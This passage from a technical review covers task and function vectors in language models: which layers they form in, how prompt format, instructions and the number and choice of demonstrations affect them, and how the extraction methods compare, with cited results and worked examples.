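In a pretrained model, researchers can only search for the best layer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang et al.) trained small transformers from scratch, mostly on number problems, to study why the best layer varies. In the simplest problem, each prompt contains pairs x, f(x) with f(x) = w · x, and the model has to infer the six numbers in w, so the task vector has to carry information about w. Yang and colleagues read this vector at the token for an output f(x) and copied it to a placeholder token in front of a new query.

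In a three-layer model, the best vector usually came from layer 2. Its mean squared error was about 1.2 for random guessing and about 0.25 with the vector, though the model's error was somewhat lower when its prompt included the examples. For f(x) = sin(w · x) in a six-layer model, the best vector usually came from layer 3. For f(x) = (ax + b) mod 1000, it came from a later layer, most often layer 5.

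One possible reason is that tasks differ in how much computation remains once the model has identified the rule. Linear regression requires only one weighted sum once w is known, and a single remaining layer might be able to compute it. However, the models for the three tasks also differed in size, so the task may not be the only cause. In deeper linear regression models, the information about w was spread over several layers, and no single layer contained a clear task vector. The vector was sometimes clearest after about four examples and became less distinct with more.

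To fix the location in advance, Yang and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

L = Σ_i [ℓ(M(P_i), f(x_(i+1))) + ℓ(M([z, x_test]; τ_i), f(x_test))], where τ_i = h_i^l

The first term is the usual error ℓ when the model M predicts the next output from the prompt P_i, which contains i examples. The second is the error on a new query without examples when the hidden state τ_i, taken after the i-th example at a chosen layer l, is injected at the placeholder z. Minimizing both terms trains the lower layers to form a useful vector at layer l and the upper layers to use it, so no sweep is needed.

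They tested this in eight-layer models with l set to 1, 3, 5 or 7. Without the extra term, injecting a task vector was hardly better than guessing. With it, the vector worked about as well as the examples themselves when l was a middle or later layer, and ordinary in-context learning was about as good as before. The vector worked less well when l was one of the first layers. This supports the explanation for why task vectors from early layers fail in language models, since even direct training could not make the first layers summarize the examples well enough.

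The extra term also made some models more robust to unfamiliar prompts. When the rule (ax + b) mod 1000 changed partway through the prompt, models trained with the term adapted to the new rule much better. For linear regression, the gain on an unfamiliar quadratic task was slight and appeared only when l was 5 or 7.

This training changes the model's weights, so it cannot locate a task vector in an existing model. Yang and colleagues also tested it only on synthetic data, in models with at most eight layers, where a middle layer is only a few layers from both the first and the last.

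## How the prompt format changes the vector

A prompt's format is everything around the examples: the separator, markers such as "Q:" and "A:", the line breaks, the language, and whether the model must write a word or choose an option. Changing the format raises the questions of whether a vector extracted in one format still works in another, and whether two formats of the same task yield the same vector. Since many different vectors can produce the same answers, a vector can work in both formats even if each format yields a different one.

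### Injecting a vector into an unfamiliar format

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from prompts of the form "Q: hot A: cold", with a line break before "A:". They added the vectors at layer 9 of GPT-J as it processed prompts in 20 other formats. Some formats changed only the markers, as in "Input: hot Output: cold", while others used an arrow or mathematical notation, as in "x: hot f(x): cold". The table gives average accuracy over their six main tasks.

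| Prompt | Original format, without → with vector | 20 other formats, without → with vector | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 5.5% → 57.5% | 6.2% → 40.0% | 65% |
| Query after shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% → 90.8% | 32.3% → 76.2% | 85% |

Todd and colleagues describe the results in the new formats as similar to the original results, but the vector loses about a third of its gain when the prompt contains only the query. It keeps more of the gain when shuffled demonstrations come before the query, perhaps because they give the model examples of the new format.

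Accuracy also varies widely around these averages. The standard deviation is 16.7 points on the query alone, about ten times the 1.7 points across random seeds in the original format, so most of it probably comes from the formats. If accuracy follows a bell curve, about one format in six falls below 23% and one in six rises above 57%. With some markers, the same vector would then work as well as it does in its original format, and with others less than half as well. Without the vector, the standard deviation on the query alone is only 4.3 points, so the formats differ mainly in how well the vector works. With shuffled demonstrations, it is 13.8 points with the vector and 12.8 without it, so the variation there may come from some formats being easier for GPT-J than others.

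The vector for antonyms also works in ordinary sentences, where x stands for the query word:

| Sentence to continue | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer sentence about looking up x in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

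The last row is the most striking, because the model gives an antonym more than half the time when prompted for a synonym. The test is easier than the one in the original format, where the vector scored a comparable 48.2%. An answer counts if the antonym appears anywhere in the next five tokens, and Todd and colleagues add the vector again at each of them. The vectors can also do more than the task requires. After the English-to-French vector turned "link" into "lien", GPT-J went on to translate the rest of the sentence into French.

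Vectors lose less accuracy between formats in newer models. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks with eight formats each in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each vector, which he calls a function vector, is the mean last-token state over 15 few-shot prompts minus the mean over 15 zero-shot prompts. For plurals, antonyms and past tenses, accuracy in the base version of Llama fell by less than 10 points when the vector came from a different format. In Gemma, accuracy on plurals was at least 99% whether or not the format changed. Llama's largest drop was 17.6 points, on English-to-Spanish translation, mainly because a few of the formats gave weak vectors to begin with.

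Nadaf's test is easier than the one used on GPT-J because each of its formats names the task, as in "The opposite of X is" or "antonym(X) =", so the model can work out what to do even without a vector. The vectors also worked best on tasks that a model already did well without help. All eight formats of a task are in English and ask for the answer itself, so the test doesn't cover bigger changes, such as switching to another language or to multiple choice.

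### Whether two formats give the same vector

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested those bigger steps. They used seven relations between words, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats:

- open-ended questions in English, with five demonstrations
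- open-ended questions in French or Spanish, with five demonstrations
- multiple-choice questions in English, with three demonstrations and four lettered options per question

They ran 1,050 prompts, 50 for every combination, through Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. They chose function-vector heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues do, but averaged the effect over all three formats. They then summed the chosen heads' outputs for each prompt.

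The vectors grouped by format rather than by concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. But vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own group when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of a letter, so the need to answer with a letter does not explain the grouping.

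Opiełka and colleagues also examined three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, their outputs grouped by concept, so these heads do carry the task. But the outputs for a concept in multiple-choice prompts were again nearly at right angles to those for the same concept in open-ended prompts. The researchers conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that no simple linear method can extract a concept common to both formats.

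That conclusion goes further than the cosines allow. Suppose a vector is the sum of a task part t of length 1 and a format part s of length 3, with all the different parts at right angles to one another:

v = t + s

Two different tasks in the same format share the format part s, so their cosine similarity is 9/(1 + 9) = 0.90. The same task in two formats shares only the task part t, so the similarity is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. These values are close to the measured ones, even though t is identical in both formats. The similarity across formats is low because t is short compared with s. Subtracting each format's average vector over many tasks would remove s and show that the task parts match.

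Some evidence suggests that changing the prompt format produces a shift common to many vectors. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used stories to extract vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, in several prompt formats, from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. When the format changed, ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the vectors' movement (measured in squared length), compared with 0.2–0.3% if each vector had moved at random. These vectors represent concepts rather than tasks, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement on task vectors before relying on it for them.

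### Choosing heads that ignore the format

Opiełka and colleagues next searched for heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity instead of the activations themselves:

1. Take one head and record its output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts. With 1,050 prompts there are 550,725 pairs.
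3. Write down the pattern that an ideal head would produce: 1 for two prompts with the same concept, whatever their formats, and 0 for two prompts with different concepts.
4. Score the head by the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size.

A made-up case with four prompts and two heads shows how the score works.

| Pair of prompts | Ideal | Head A | Head B |
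|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended / antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Plural, open-ended / plural, multiple choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Antonym, open-ended / plural, open-ended | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym, multiple choice / plural, multiple choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonym, open-ended / plural, multiple choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Antonym, multiple choice / plural, open-ended | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

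Head A's two highest similarities are for the pairs that share a concept, and it scores 0.83, the highest score possible with so many ties among the ideal values. Head B's similarities depend mostly on the format, and it scores 0.

Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. These vectors grouped by concept across prompt formats, but not perfectly, since vectors from the same type of question still had a mean similarity of 0.55.

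The two kinds of vector come from almost entirely different heads, though the heads are in similar layers. No head was in the top five of both rankings in any of the four models. Among the top 20, the rankings shared four heads in Qwen 2.5 7B, one each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.

### How function vectors and concept vectors perform

To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three demonstrations of one concept, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. Without a vector, the models tend to translate the query. A vector for the first concept should make them apply that concept instead. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on the query "salty". Without a vector, the model gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. Each entry is the largest rise in probability, in percentage points.

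| Format the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | First part of "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector works slightly better in the format of the prompts it was extracted from, but it also reproduces that format elsewhere. A vector extracted from French prompts produces French antonyms, and one extracted from multiple-choice prompts produces the bracket that comes before an option's letter. Function vectors from Spanish prompts favored French translations almost as much as those from French prompts, so they seem to encode a general instruction to use a foreign language.

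Results for the other concepts were more mixed. Function vectors usually had the larger effect within their own format and often lost it in other formats, especially when they came from multiple-choice prompts, but for some concepts and models the effect persisted. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less. Opiełka and colleagues also measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed when the vector came from a different format, and the change was smaller with concept vectors in all four models. In another test, a concept vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym when the demonstrations were in Spanish. It seems that the vector strengthens the antonym relation and the prompt determines the language.

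Concept vectors are still poor task vectors because they cannot replace demonstrations. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, but they had almost no effect on a query with no demonstrations.

Function-vector heads also appear to carry information that can be used across formats. Opiełka and colleagues repeated the causal search in Llama 3.1 70B, inserting heads' outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. With outputs from multiple-choice prompts, the best head raised the probability of the right open-ended English answer by 0.23 on average. The best heads were mostly the usual function-vector heads, and none were concept-vector heads. From open-ended English to multiple choice, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.02.

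The multiple-choice function vector may have produced a bracket after "salty" because it was scaled up. The causal search inserts a head's output at its natural size, whereas the ambiguous-prompt test multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, which also amplified any format information in them. Within each model, the test also used the same strength and number of heads for both kinds of vector, and these settings may have suited one kind better.

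### Removing template words, word order and correct labels

For context vectors, Li and colleagues altered the demonstrations in three ways before extraction.

| Change to each demonstration | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove template words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:" | Noticeable drop |
| Shuffle all the words | Clear drop |
| Replace the label with a random one | Almost none |

The first two results have more than one explanation. Removing the template words from the demonstrations creates a mismatch with the queries, which still contain them, so the drop in performance could come from the mismatch or from missing information about the task. Removing the words from the queries as well would help to separate the two. Shuffling destroys the grammar, but if the label is shuffled too, the last token, where the method reads its activations, may no longer be a label.

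Template tokens matter to other methods partly because the task vector forms there. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that, in prompts where a colon precedes each answer, last-token vectors and function vectors tended to work only when read at those colons. Someone who changes the template therefore has to find the right token again.

The harmlessness of random labels follows from how the context vector is made. The model processes each demonstration separately, so it never sees several labels together and cannot infer a rule from them. Its activations after a review and a label can be split into three parts:

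activation = (part from the review) + (part from the label) + (part from how well they match)

Randomizing the labels does not change the average of the first part, and it hardly changes the average of the second as long as each label remains about as frequent as before. It removes only the third part, and the results suggest that the method makes little use of it.

Random labels ruin calibration, the step that trains the injection weights, because its loss is the negative log-probability of whatever label comes with each text. Suppose the model can already tell good reviews from bad ones and gives the true label a probability of 0.9. With correct labels, its average loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. With random labels, half of the targets are wrong, so the average becomes

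½ × (−ln 0.9) + ½ × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 1.20

A model that ignored the review and gave each label a probability of 0.5 would have a lower loss, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Gradient descent therefore pushes the weights toward ignoring the review, and even a good context vector cannot correct this.

This tolerance of random labels should not extend to lookup tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. The reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" make a sentiment task clear even if half the labels are wrong, but shuffling the outputs of antonym demonstrations hides the relation that defines the task.

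### Instructions instead of demonstrations

Replacing the demonstrations with a written instruction changes the prompt more than any change of template does. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" contains no examples, but it leads to the same answers as a list of countries with their capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt on about 50 tasks.

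Llama 3.1 405B wrote many possible instructions for each task from demonstrations, and the five that worked best for each model were kept. The causal search also needs an uninformative prompt. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so it was replaced with random tokens, a Wikipedia passage, or an instruction for a different task, each of similar length and probability to the original.

In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts containing only the query from below 20% to above 50%. They were much more effective in models with post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The best heads for instructions were mostly different from the best heads for demonstrations. Of the top 20 for each, seven were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. That is more than chance, since two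 random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered 85% of queries correctly with either ten demonstrations or a good instruction, so the heads didn't differ because one kind of prompt failed.

Davidson and colleagues then added both vectors at the same layer. In three of their four main models, the pair did better than either vector alone. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the fixed injection layer, a third of the way through the network, worked poorly for these vectors. The pair may do better because the two vectors carry different information, or because adding two vectors is a stronger intervention than adding one. As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice, which sometimes worked about as well as the pair. This control did less well when they chose the best layer for each model, so some of the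 benefit probably comes from combining the two different vectors.

Swapping the two sets of heads lowered accuracy. The drop was generally smaller when heads chosen with instructions were used on demonstrations than when heads chosen with demonstrations were used on instructions. Each type of vector also did worse in the other's test, and instruction vectors dropped more. These vectors come from the heads that best restored the answer after an irrelevant instruction, and shuffled demonstrations are a different kind of prompt.

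Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and demonstrations do not produce a common task representation "through function vectors". They cannot rule out a common representation that this method misses, and they used a single question-and-answer template throughout.

### How to check a vector in two formats

Anyone who plans to use a vector outside the format it came from can test it with a few extra runs:

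1. Write the same demonstrations in two formats, A and B, and extract a vector from each at the token just before the answer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For reference, also compare two vectors from different demonstrations in format A, which shows how much similarity to expect when only the sample changes.
3. If vectors for several other tasks are available in both formats, subtract each format's average and compare again. A large rise suggests that the formats differ mainly by a common shift.
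4. Inject each vector into queries in both formats, and measure accuracy without a vector as well. Choose the layer and strength on separate examples.

The last step might give these invented results:

| Vector | Queries in format A | Queries in format B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% |
| From format A | 60% | 40% |
| From format B | 35% | 65% |

Scores are best compared within a column, because one format may be easier than the other. In format A, the vector from format B adds 30 points and the native vector adds 55, so a little over half of the effect transfers. In format B, the vector from format A adds 25 points of a possible 50.

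If the cosine similarity and the accuracies disagree, the conclusion should rest on the accuracies. Across Nadaf's pairs of formats, after accounting for a vector's task, its cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well it transferred. The injection test is therefore worth running whether the cosine is low or high.

Wrong answers that contain brackets, option letters or words in the wrong language mean that the vector also encodes the format of the prompts it was extracted from. Averaging vectors extracted from several formats should weaken this effect, for the same reason that varying the dummy query weakens the trace of any one word. If the format parts are at right angles to each other and equally long, averaging over nine formats leaves a format part a third as long as each original and doesn't change the shared task part.

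## How many demonstrations to use, and which

The number of examples used to make a task vector can be hard to determine because papers often conflate three counts: the demonstrations in each prompt, the prompts averaged, and the labeled examples used to choose heads or layers or to train weights. For example, Todd and colleagues' function vectors average 100 ten-shot prompts per task. Each prompt contains ten demonstrations and a query with a known answer, so one vector can use up to 1,100 distinct labeled pairs.

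The table gives a typical setup for each method. The numbers for last-token and state vectors come from Li and colleagues' state-vector experiments, and those for in-context and context vectors come from Li and colleagues' work on implicit in-context learning.

| Method | Demonstrations per prompt | Prompts combined | Labeled examples for choosing or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token vector | 10 | 1 | Development set for the layer: about 58 pairs for plurals, over 700 for antonyms |
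| State vector | 10 | 1, with seven separators averaged | The same development set |
| In-context vector | None; each text runs alone | 5 pairs per class | Strength chosen by hand; number of examples not stated |
| Function vector | 10 | 100 | 25 shuffled prompts on each of 18 tasks, for the heads |
| Context vector | 1 | 5 per class | The same examples, for the scalars |
| Learned task vector | None | None | For antonyms, 240 pairs for training and 160 for stopping |
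| Linear-map task vector | Up to 30 | 256, combined by regression | None beyond the demonstrations; the 256 queries are unlabeled |

Some methods average over many prompts, so a comparison "at ten shots" can be between a method that used ten labeled pairs and one that used hundreds. The prompts in an average also overlap. The plurals dataset has only 205 pairs, so if 100 prompts have 1,100 places to fill, each pair appears more than five times on average. Prompts that share demonstrations are not independent, so averaging 100 of them reduces the variance by less than a factor of 100.

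### Why averaging cannot replace longer prompts

A short prompt may leave the task undecided, and the vector then reflects that uncertainty. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied this in small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model has to work out which die it is. They write the hidden state as

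h ≈ μ + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν

where μ is the average state, θ_k the task vector for die k, and ν a part that depends on the current token. The weights β_k are positive and sum to 1. They closely followed the posterior probabilities, meaning the probability of each die given the rolls so far. The same held for linear regression and for sequences generated by Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. When Yan and colleagues replaced the weights with random ones, the outputs moved toward the matching mixture of predictions, so the model does use this blend.

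Suppose a prompt could show either of two tasks, A and B, equally likely at first, and each demonstration is three times as probable under A. The posterior probability of A is 3/4 after one demonstration, 9/10 after two, and 81/82 after four. A one-shot vector would then be three parts θ_A to one part θ_B, and the average of a hundred one-shot vectors would still be about a quarter θ_B. Averaging over prompts reduces variance, but removing this bias requires more demonstrations per prompt.

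In 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, hidden states on word tasks similarly moved toward the vector for the right task as demonstrations accumulated. Yan and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three invented personalities, and the weight on the correct personality rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small models because nobody knows the exact posterior in a pretrained model and the researchers did not intervene on its hidden states.

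The blend also covers only tasks the model already knows. When Yan and colleagues applied an unnatural change to the words in a familiar task, the states stayed nearly at right angles to the vectors for the familiar tasks, no matter how many demonstrations came first.

### How the demonstrations in one prompt add up

Since most function vectors are averages over many prompts, they reveal little about any single demonstration. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took a separate function vector from each prompt and split it into contributions:

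1. Choose the function-vector heads by their causal effect, as usual.
2. Run one n-shot prompt and sum the heads' outputs at the last separator. This is v.
3. Run the prompt again, but let the last separator attend only to demonstration i and the query. The heads now give v_i.
4. Fit v ≈ w_1 v_1 + … + w_n v_n by least squares, with the same weights for every prompt in a batch.

They did this with 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector and an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.875. Injecting the sum gave most of the accuracy that injecting the real vector did.

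It is informative that one fixed set of five weights works for a whole batch of five-shot prompts. An attention head's output is always a weighted sum, but the head normally computes new weights for each prompt, and hiding the other demonstrations changes where it attends.

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues used contributions from the wrong prompts for the same task, and R² often still reached 0.70–0.80. Apparently, most of a function vector reflects what all prompts for a task share, probably including their format, and the choice of demonstrations explains only a modest remainder. The sum was also less exact in a check on two tasks with 20 demonstrations, where R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.90.

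### Which demonstrations count most

Wang and colleagues tested which demonstrations the model favors using prompts in which some examples fit two tasks. For example, "let → let" could be a past tense or a copy, whereas "make → made" rules out copying. They compared the normal model with one in which the demonstrations could not attend to one another. The table shows the fitted weights in Gemma 2 2B with five demonstrations. In the past-tense prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations are unambiguous.

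| Prompt and model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, demonstrations isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, normal model | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tenses, demonstrations isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tenses, normal model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When demonstrations are isolated, later ones have more influence, and unambiguous ones have slightly more influence than ambiguous ones. In the normal model, the two unambiguous past-tense demonstrations dominate.

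The individual weights should be interpreted cautiously because contributions to the same task are very similar, so a regression can shift weight between them with little effect on the fit. In the normal model, the second demonstration has also attended to the first, so its contribution is not purely its own. Direct measurements of attention are more reliable, and they show the same pattern. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the heads' attention to demonstrations when isolated and 61% in the normal model. For ordinary tasks such as capitals, attention was spread almost evenly.

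Attention between demonstrations could improve the vector in two ways. It could change how much attention the heads pay to each demonstration (the routing), or it could change the content they copy from it. Wang and colleagues switched these on separately and measured the best injection accuracy F in all four combinations. They credited routing with its average gain over both orders of switching:

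routing's share = ½ [F(routing only) − F(neither)] + ½ [F(both) − F(content only)]

Suppose accuracy is 40% with neither routing nor content, 60% with routing only, 45% with content only and 70% with both. Routing adds 20 points without content and 25 points with it, so its share is the average, 22.5 points, and content's share is the remaining 7.5. On prompts with ambiguous examples, routing contributed at least 5 points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt setup, and content did so in 56. On ordinary prompts, neither routing nor content contributed 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations.

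For a task like naming capitals, the choice of correct pairs seems to matter little. If the pairs could also fit another rule, it makes sense to include some that don't fit that rule. The model already gives ambiguous pairs less weight, but they still take up space in the prompt.

### Prompts that mix two tasks

Sometimes a prompt contains demonstrations of several tasks, by design or because some labels follow a different rule. Xiong and colleagues found that the model then divides its probability among the tasks' answers. They prompted Llama 3 70B with addition problems whose sums were written in digits, English, French or Spanish, using 20 demonstrations of each. For one query, the model gave one of the four correct answers a probability of 52% and each of the other three between 11% and 22%.

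When a prompt mixes tasks, its task vector is mixed too. Xiong and colleagues extracted last-token vectors in Llama 3 8B from prompts with different proportions of three tasks, and plotted them on the two axes that best separated the tasks. Vectors from equal mixtures of all three tasks fell near the center, and vectors from mixtures of two tasks fell roughly on the line between those tasks' vectors. Mixed vectors probably also contain something that these axes don't show, because artificial blends of single-task vectors gave more irrelevant answers than mixed prompts did.

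These mixtures fit Wang and colleagues' sums better than they fit a posterior over single tasks. Suppose a prompt contains 12 demonstrations of task A and 8 of task B, each three times as probable under its own task as under the other. If the whole prompt had to come from one task, the odds would be 3¹² to 3⁸, or 81 to 1, in favor of A, and the vector would be almost pure θ_A. A sum over demonstrations would give a blend of about 60% A and 40% B, which is closer to what Xiong and colleagues saw. If some demonstrations in a dataset are mislabeled, the rule they follow will therefore probably affect the extracted vector, even if they are a minority.

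### From ten examples to thousands

With 100 labeled examples, one option is to extract a state vector from each group of ten and average the ten vectors. Li and colleagues compared this with a method they call divide-and-conquer aggregation:

1. Divide the examples into groups at random. In each group, use one example's input as the dummy query and the rest as demonstrations, and extract a state vector.
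2. Build a new prompt from the examples that served as dummy queries, now with their answers, and add a fresh dummy query.
3. Run the model on this prompt, and at each demonstration's separator overwrite the attention outputs with the state vector of its group.
4. Extract the final state vector from the last separator.

The final prompt has only ten demonstrations, but each separator carries information from a whole group. This gets around the limit on prompt length. Unlike averaging, it also lets the model combine the groups itself.

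In Llama 2 7B and GPT-J, averaging and divide-and-conquer both improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100. Averaging was ahead at first, but divide-and-conquer overtook it as examples were added. Divide-and-conquer probably started slowly because 20 examples split into two groups leave only two demonstrations in the final prompt. Adding groups lengthens that prompt, whereas averaging more ten-shot vectors only makes a ten-shot vector less noisy.

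Context vectors can use far more examples than few-shot prompting because the model processes each one separately. In Llama 2 7B, few-shot prompting peaked at around five demonstrations per class. Implicit in-context learning handled hundreds or thousands without losing accuracy, and it overtook few-shot prompting with only a modest number. Li and colleagues used the added examples both to average the vector and to train the scalars that inject it. The training probably benefited more, since random labels ruined the scalars but hardly affected the vector. Training also accounts for the added compute, since a hundred passes over 1,000 examples process 100,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for a set of ten.

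Related tasks can supply extra examples. Li and colleagues averaged the context vectors and scalars of earlier tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose scalars resembled the new task's, and then trained the scalars again starting from that average. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.2% on five-level film ratings and from 87.7% to 90.0% on another set of film reviews. The second round of training may account for part of the gain.

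### Whether poor demonstrations spoil the vector

Few-shot prompting can fail with an unlucky choice or order of demonstrations. Li and colleagues drew 20 random sets of demonstrations, picked the one with the worst few-shot accuracy on held-out data, and used it for both few-shot prompting and implicit in-context learning. Compared with ordinary demonstrations, this set lowered accuracy by 7 points for few-shot prompting but only 0.5 points for implicit in-context learning.

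This helps someone who has only demonstrations that work badly in a prompt, but it does not mean that context vectors are insensitive to the choice of examples. The test used the set that was worst for prompting, and a different set may be worst for context vectors. Part of the 7 points may also come from a bad ordering of the demonstrations, which cannot affect a context vector.

In the main results from the same experiments, however, accuracy with the context vector varied more than few-shot accuracy on five of the nine tasks and less on the other four, over five random choices of demonstrations. The average standard deviation was 3.0 points for the context vector and 2.6 for few-shot prompting. Some of that variation may come from the noise added in training, but drawing new examples clearly still risks lower accuracy.

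### One vector as one representative demonstration

Better and more numerous examples may not help if a single vector cannot hold the task. Dong and colleagues derive their conjecture, that an injected vector acts like one combined demonstration, in a simplified transformer without softmax or MLPs. Such a model can answer a query x by estimating a matrix from the demonstrations (x_i, y_i) and multiplying:

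W = Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ, answer = Wx

The arrow token gathers a combined input x̄ = Σ β_i x_i and a combined output ȳ = Σ β_i y_i, with the same weights β_i. If only the arrow token's vector is available, the estimate becomes W = ȳ x̄ᵀ, and the answer to a query x is ȳ (x̄ · x). This W has rank one, so every answer is a multiple of ȳ, whatever the query.

For example, suppose the task is to swap the two entries of a vector, with demonstrations (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). With both demonstrations, the model gets the exact rule. Averaging them into one gives (½, ½) → (½, ½), from which the model outputs (¼, ¼) for both inputs.

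More generally, if a rank-one W maps x to y and y to x, both must be multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice then gives c²x = x, so c is 1 or −1. One vector could therefore handle a two-way task only if each output equals its input or the negative of its input.

To test this, Dong and colleagues mixed each task with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". They gave LLaMA 7B ten demonstrations. Each cell shows accuracy with the few-shot prompt, then with the vector.

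| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case ↔ upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Present tense ↔ gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular ↔ plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English ↔ French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% / 73% |
| Copying | – | – | 100% / 98% |

Changing case is the clearest example because the prompt works perfectly, while the vector usually gives the right letter but is close to chance on its case. The mixed translation task is weaker evidence, since the prompt itself scores only 54%. Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions consistent with the theory, if the representations of opposites are roughly each other's negatives. A simpler explanation for antonyms is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions.

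The choice of dummy query may also explain the failures. If the dummy query is "D", the model may encode the operation that query needs, "make it lower case", and the vector would then apply it to every new query. That would also give about 50% accuracy, even without any limit on rank.

Taken literally, the theory also rules out tasks that task vectors can handle. A rank-one map can send France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo only if the two capitals have parallel representations, yet one task vector works for many countries. The simplified model has no stored facts, whereas a language model can look up the capital once it has identified the task. A safer reading of the conjecture is that a vector gives the model about as much information as one good demonstration.

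In LLaMA 13B, the task vector reached 85% on grammatical tasks with only the query in the prompt, compared with 56% for a prompt with one real demonstration. On translation, the vector reached 74% and the one-demonstration prompt 58%, while on factual knowledge they were nearly equal, at 69% and 70%. The vector may have done better on grammar and translation because a combination of ten demonstrations is more typical of the task than a single random one.

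Dong and colleagues also overwrite every arrow in a few-shot prompt, because if one vector acts as one demonstration, several should do better. They tested prompts with one to four demonstrations and extracted each vector from a separate ten-shot prompt. Compared with overwriting only the last arrow, this raised accuracy on the mixed two-way tasks by 1.3 to 2.1 points, but translation and grammatical tasks each got slightly worse in three of the four settings. It also uses more data, because a prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows and so needs five ten-shot prompts instead of one. Adding ordinary demonstrations had a much larger effect. With only the last arrow overwritten, going from one demonstration to four raised accuracy on the two-way tasks from 60.4% to 70.4%.

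## Testing a vector and comparing the methods

Three groups have compared function vectors with last-token vectors on queries without demonstrations, and each got a different result.

| Study | Model | Last-token vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-J | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| Li and colleagues, on state vectors | Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 22.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, on learned task vectors | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 37.3% |

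This disagreement is too large to be due to chance. In GPT-J, for example, both averages had a standard deviation below 2 points across random seeds. But the three groups used different models and tasks, and they built and injected the vectors differently.

### Why averaged states did so badly in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues added the raw average of many last-token states to the query's state, while the other two groups overwrote the query's state. Adding dilutes the task information, as the toy example showed. Todd and colleagues also fixed the layer at 9 for the function vector and apparently for the averaged state too, although that layer suited the averaged state badly. On antonyms, the averaged state reached 24.3% at layer 12, against 48.2% for the function vector at layer 9.

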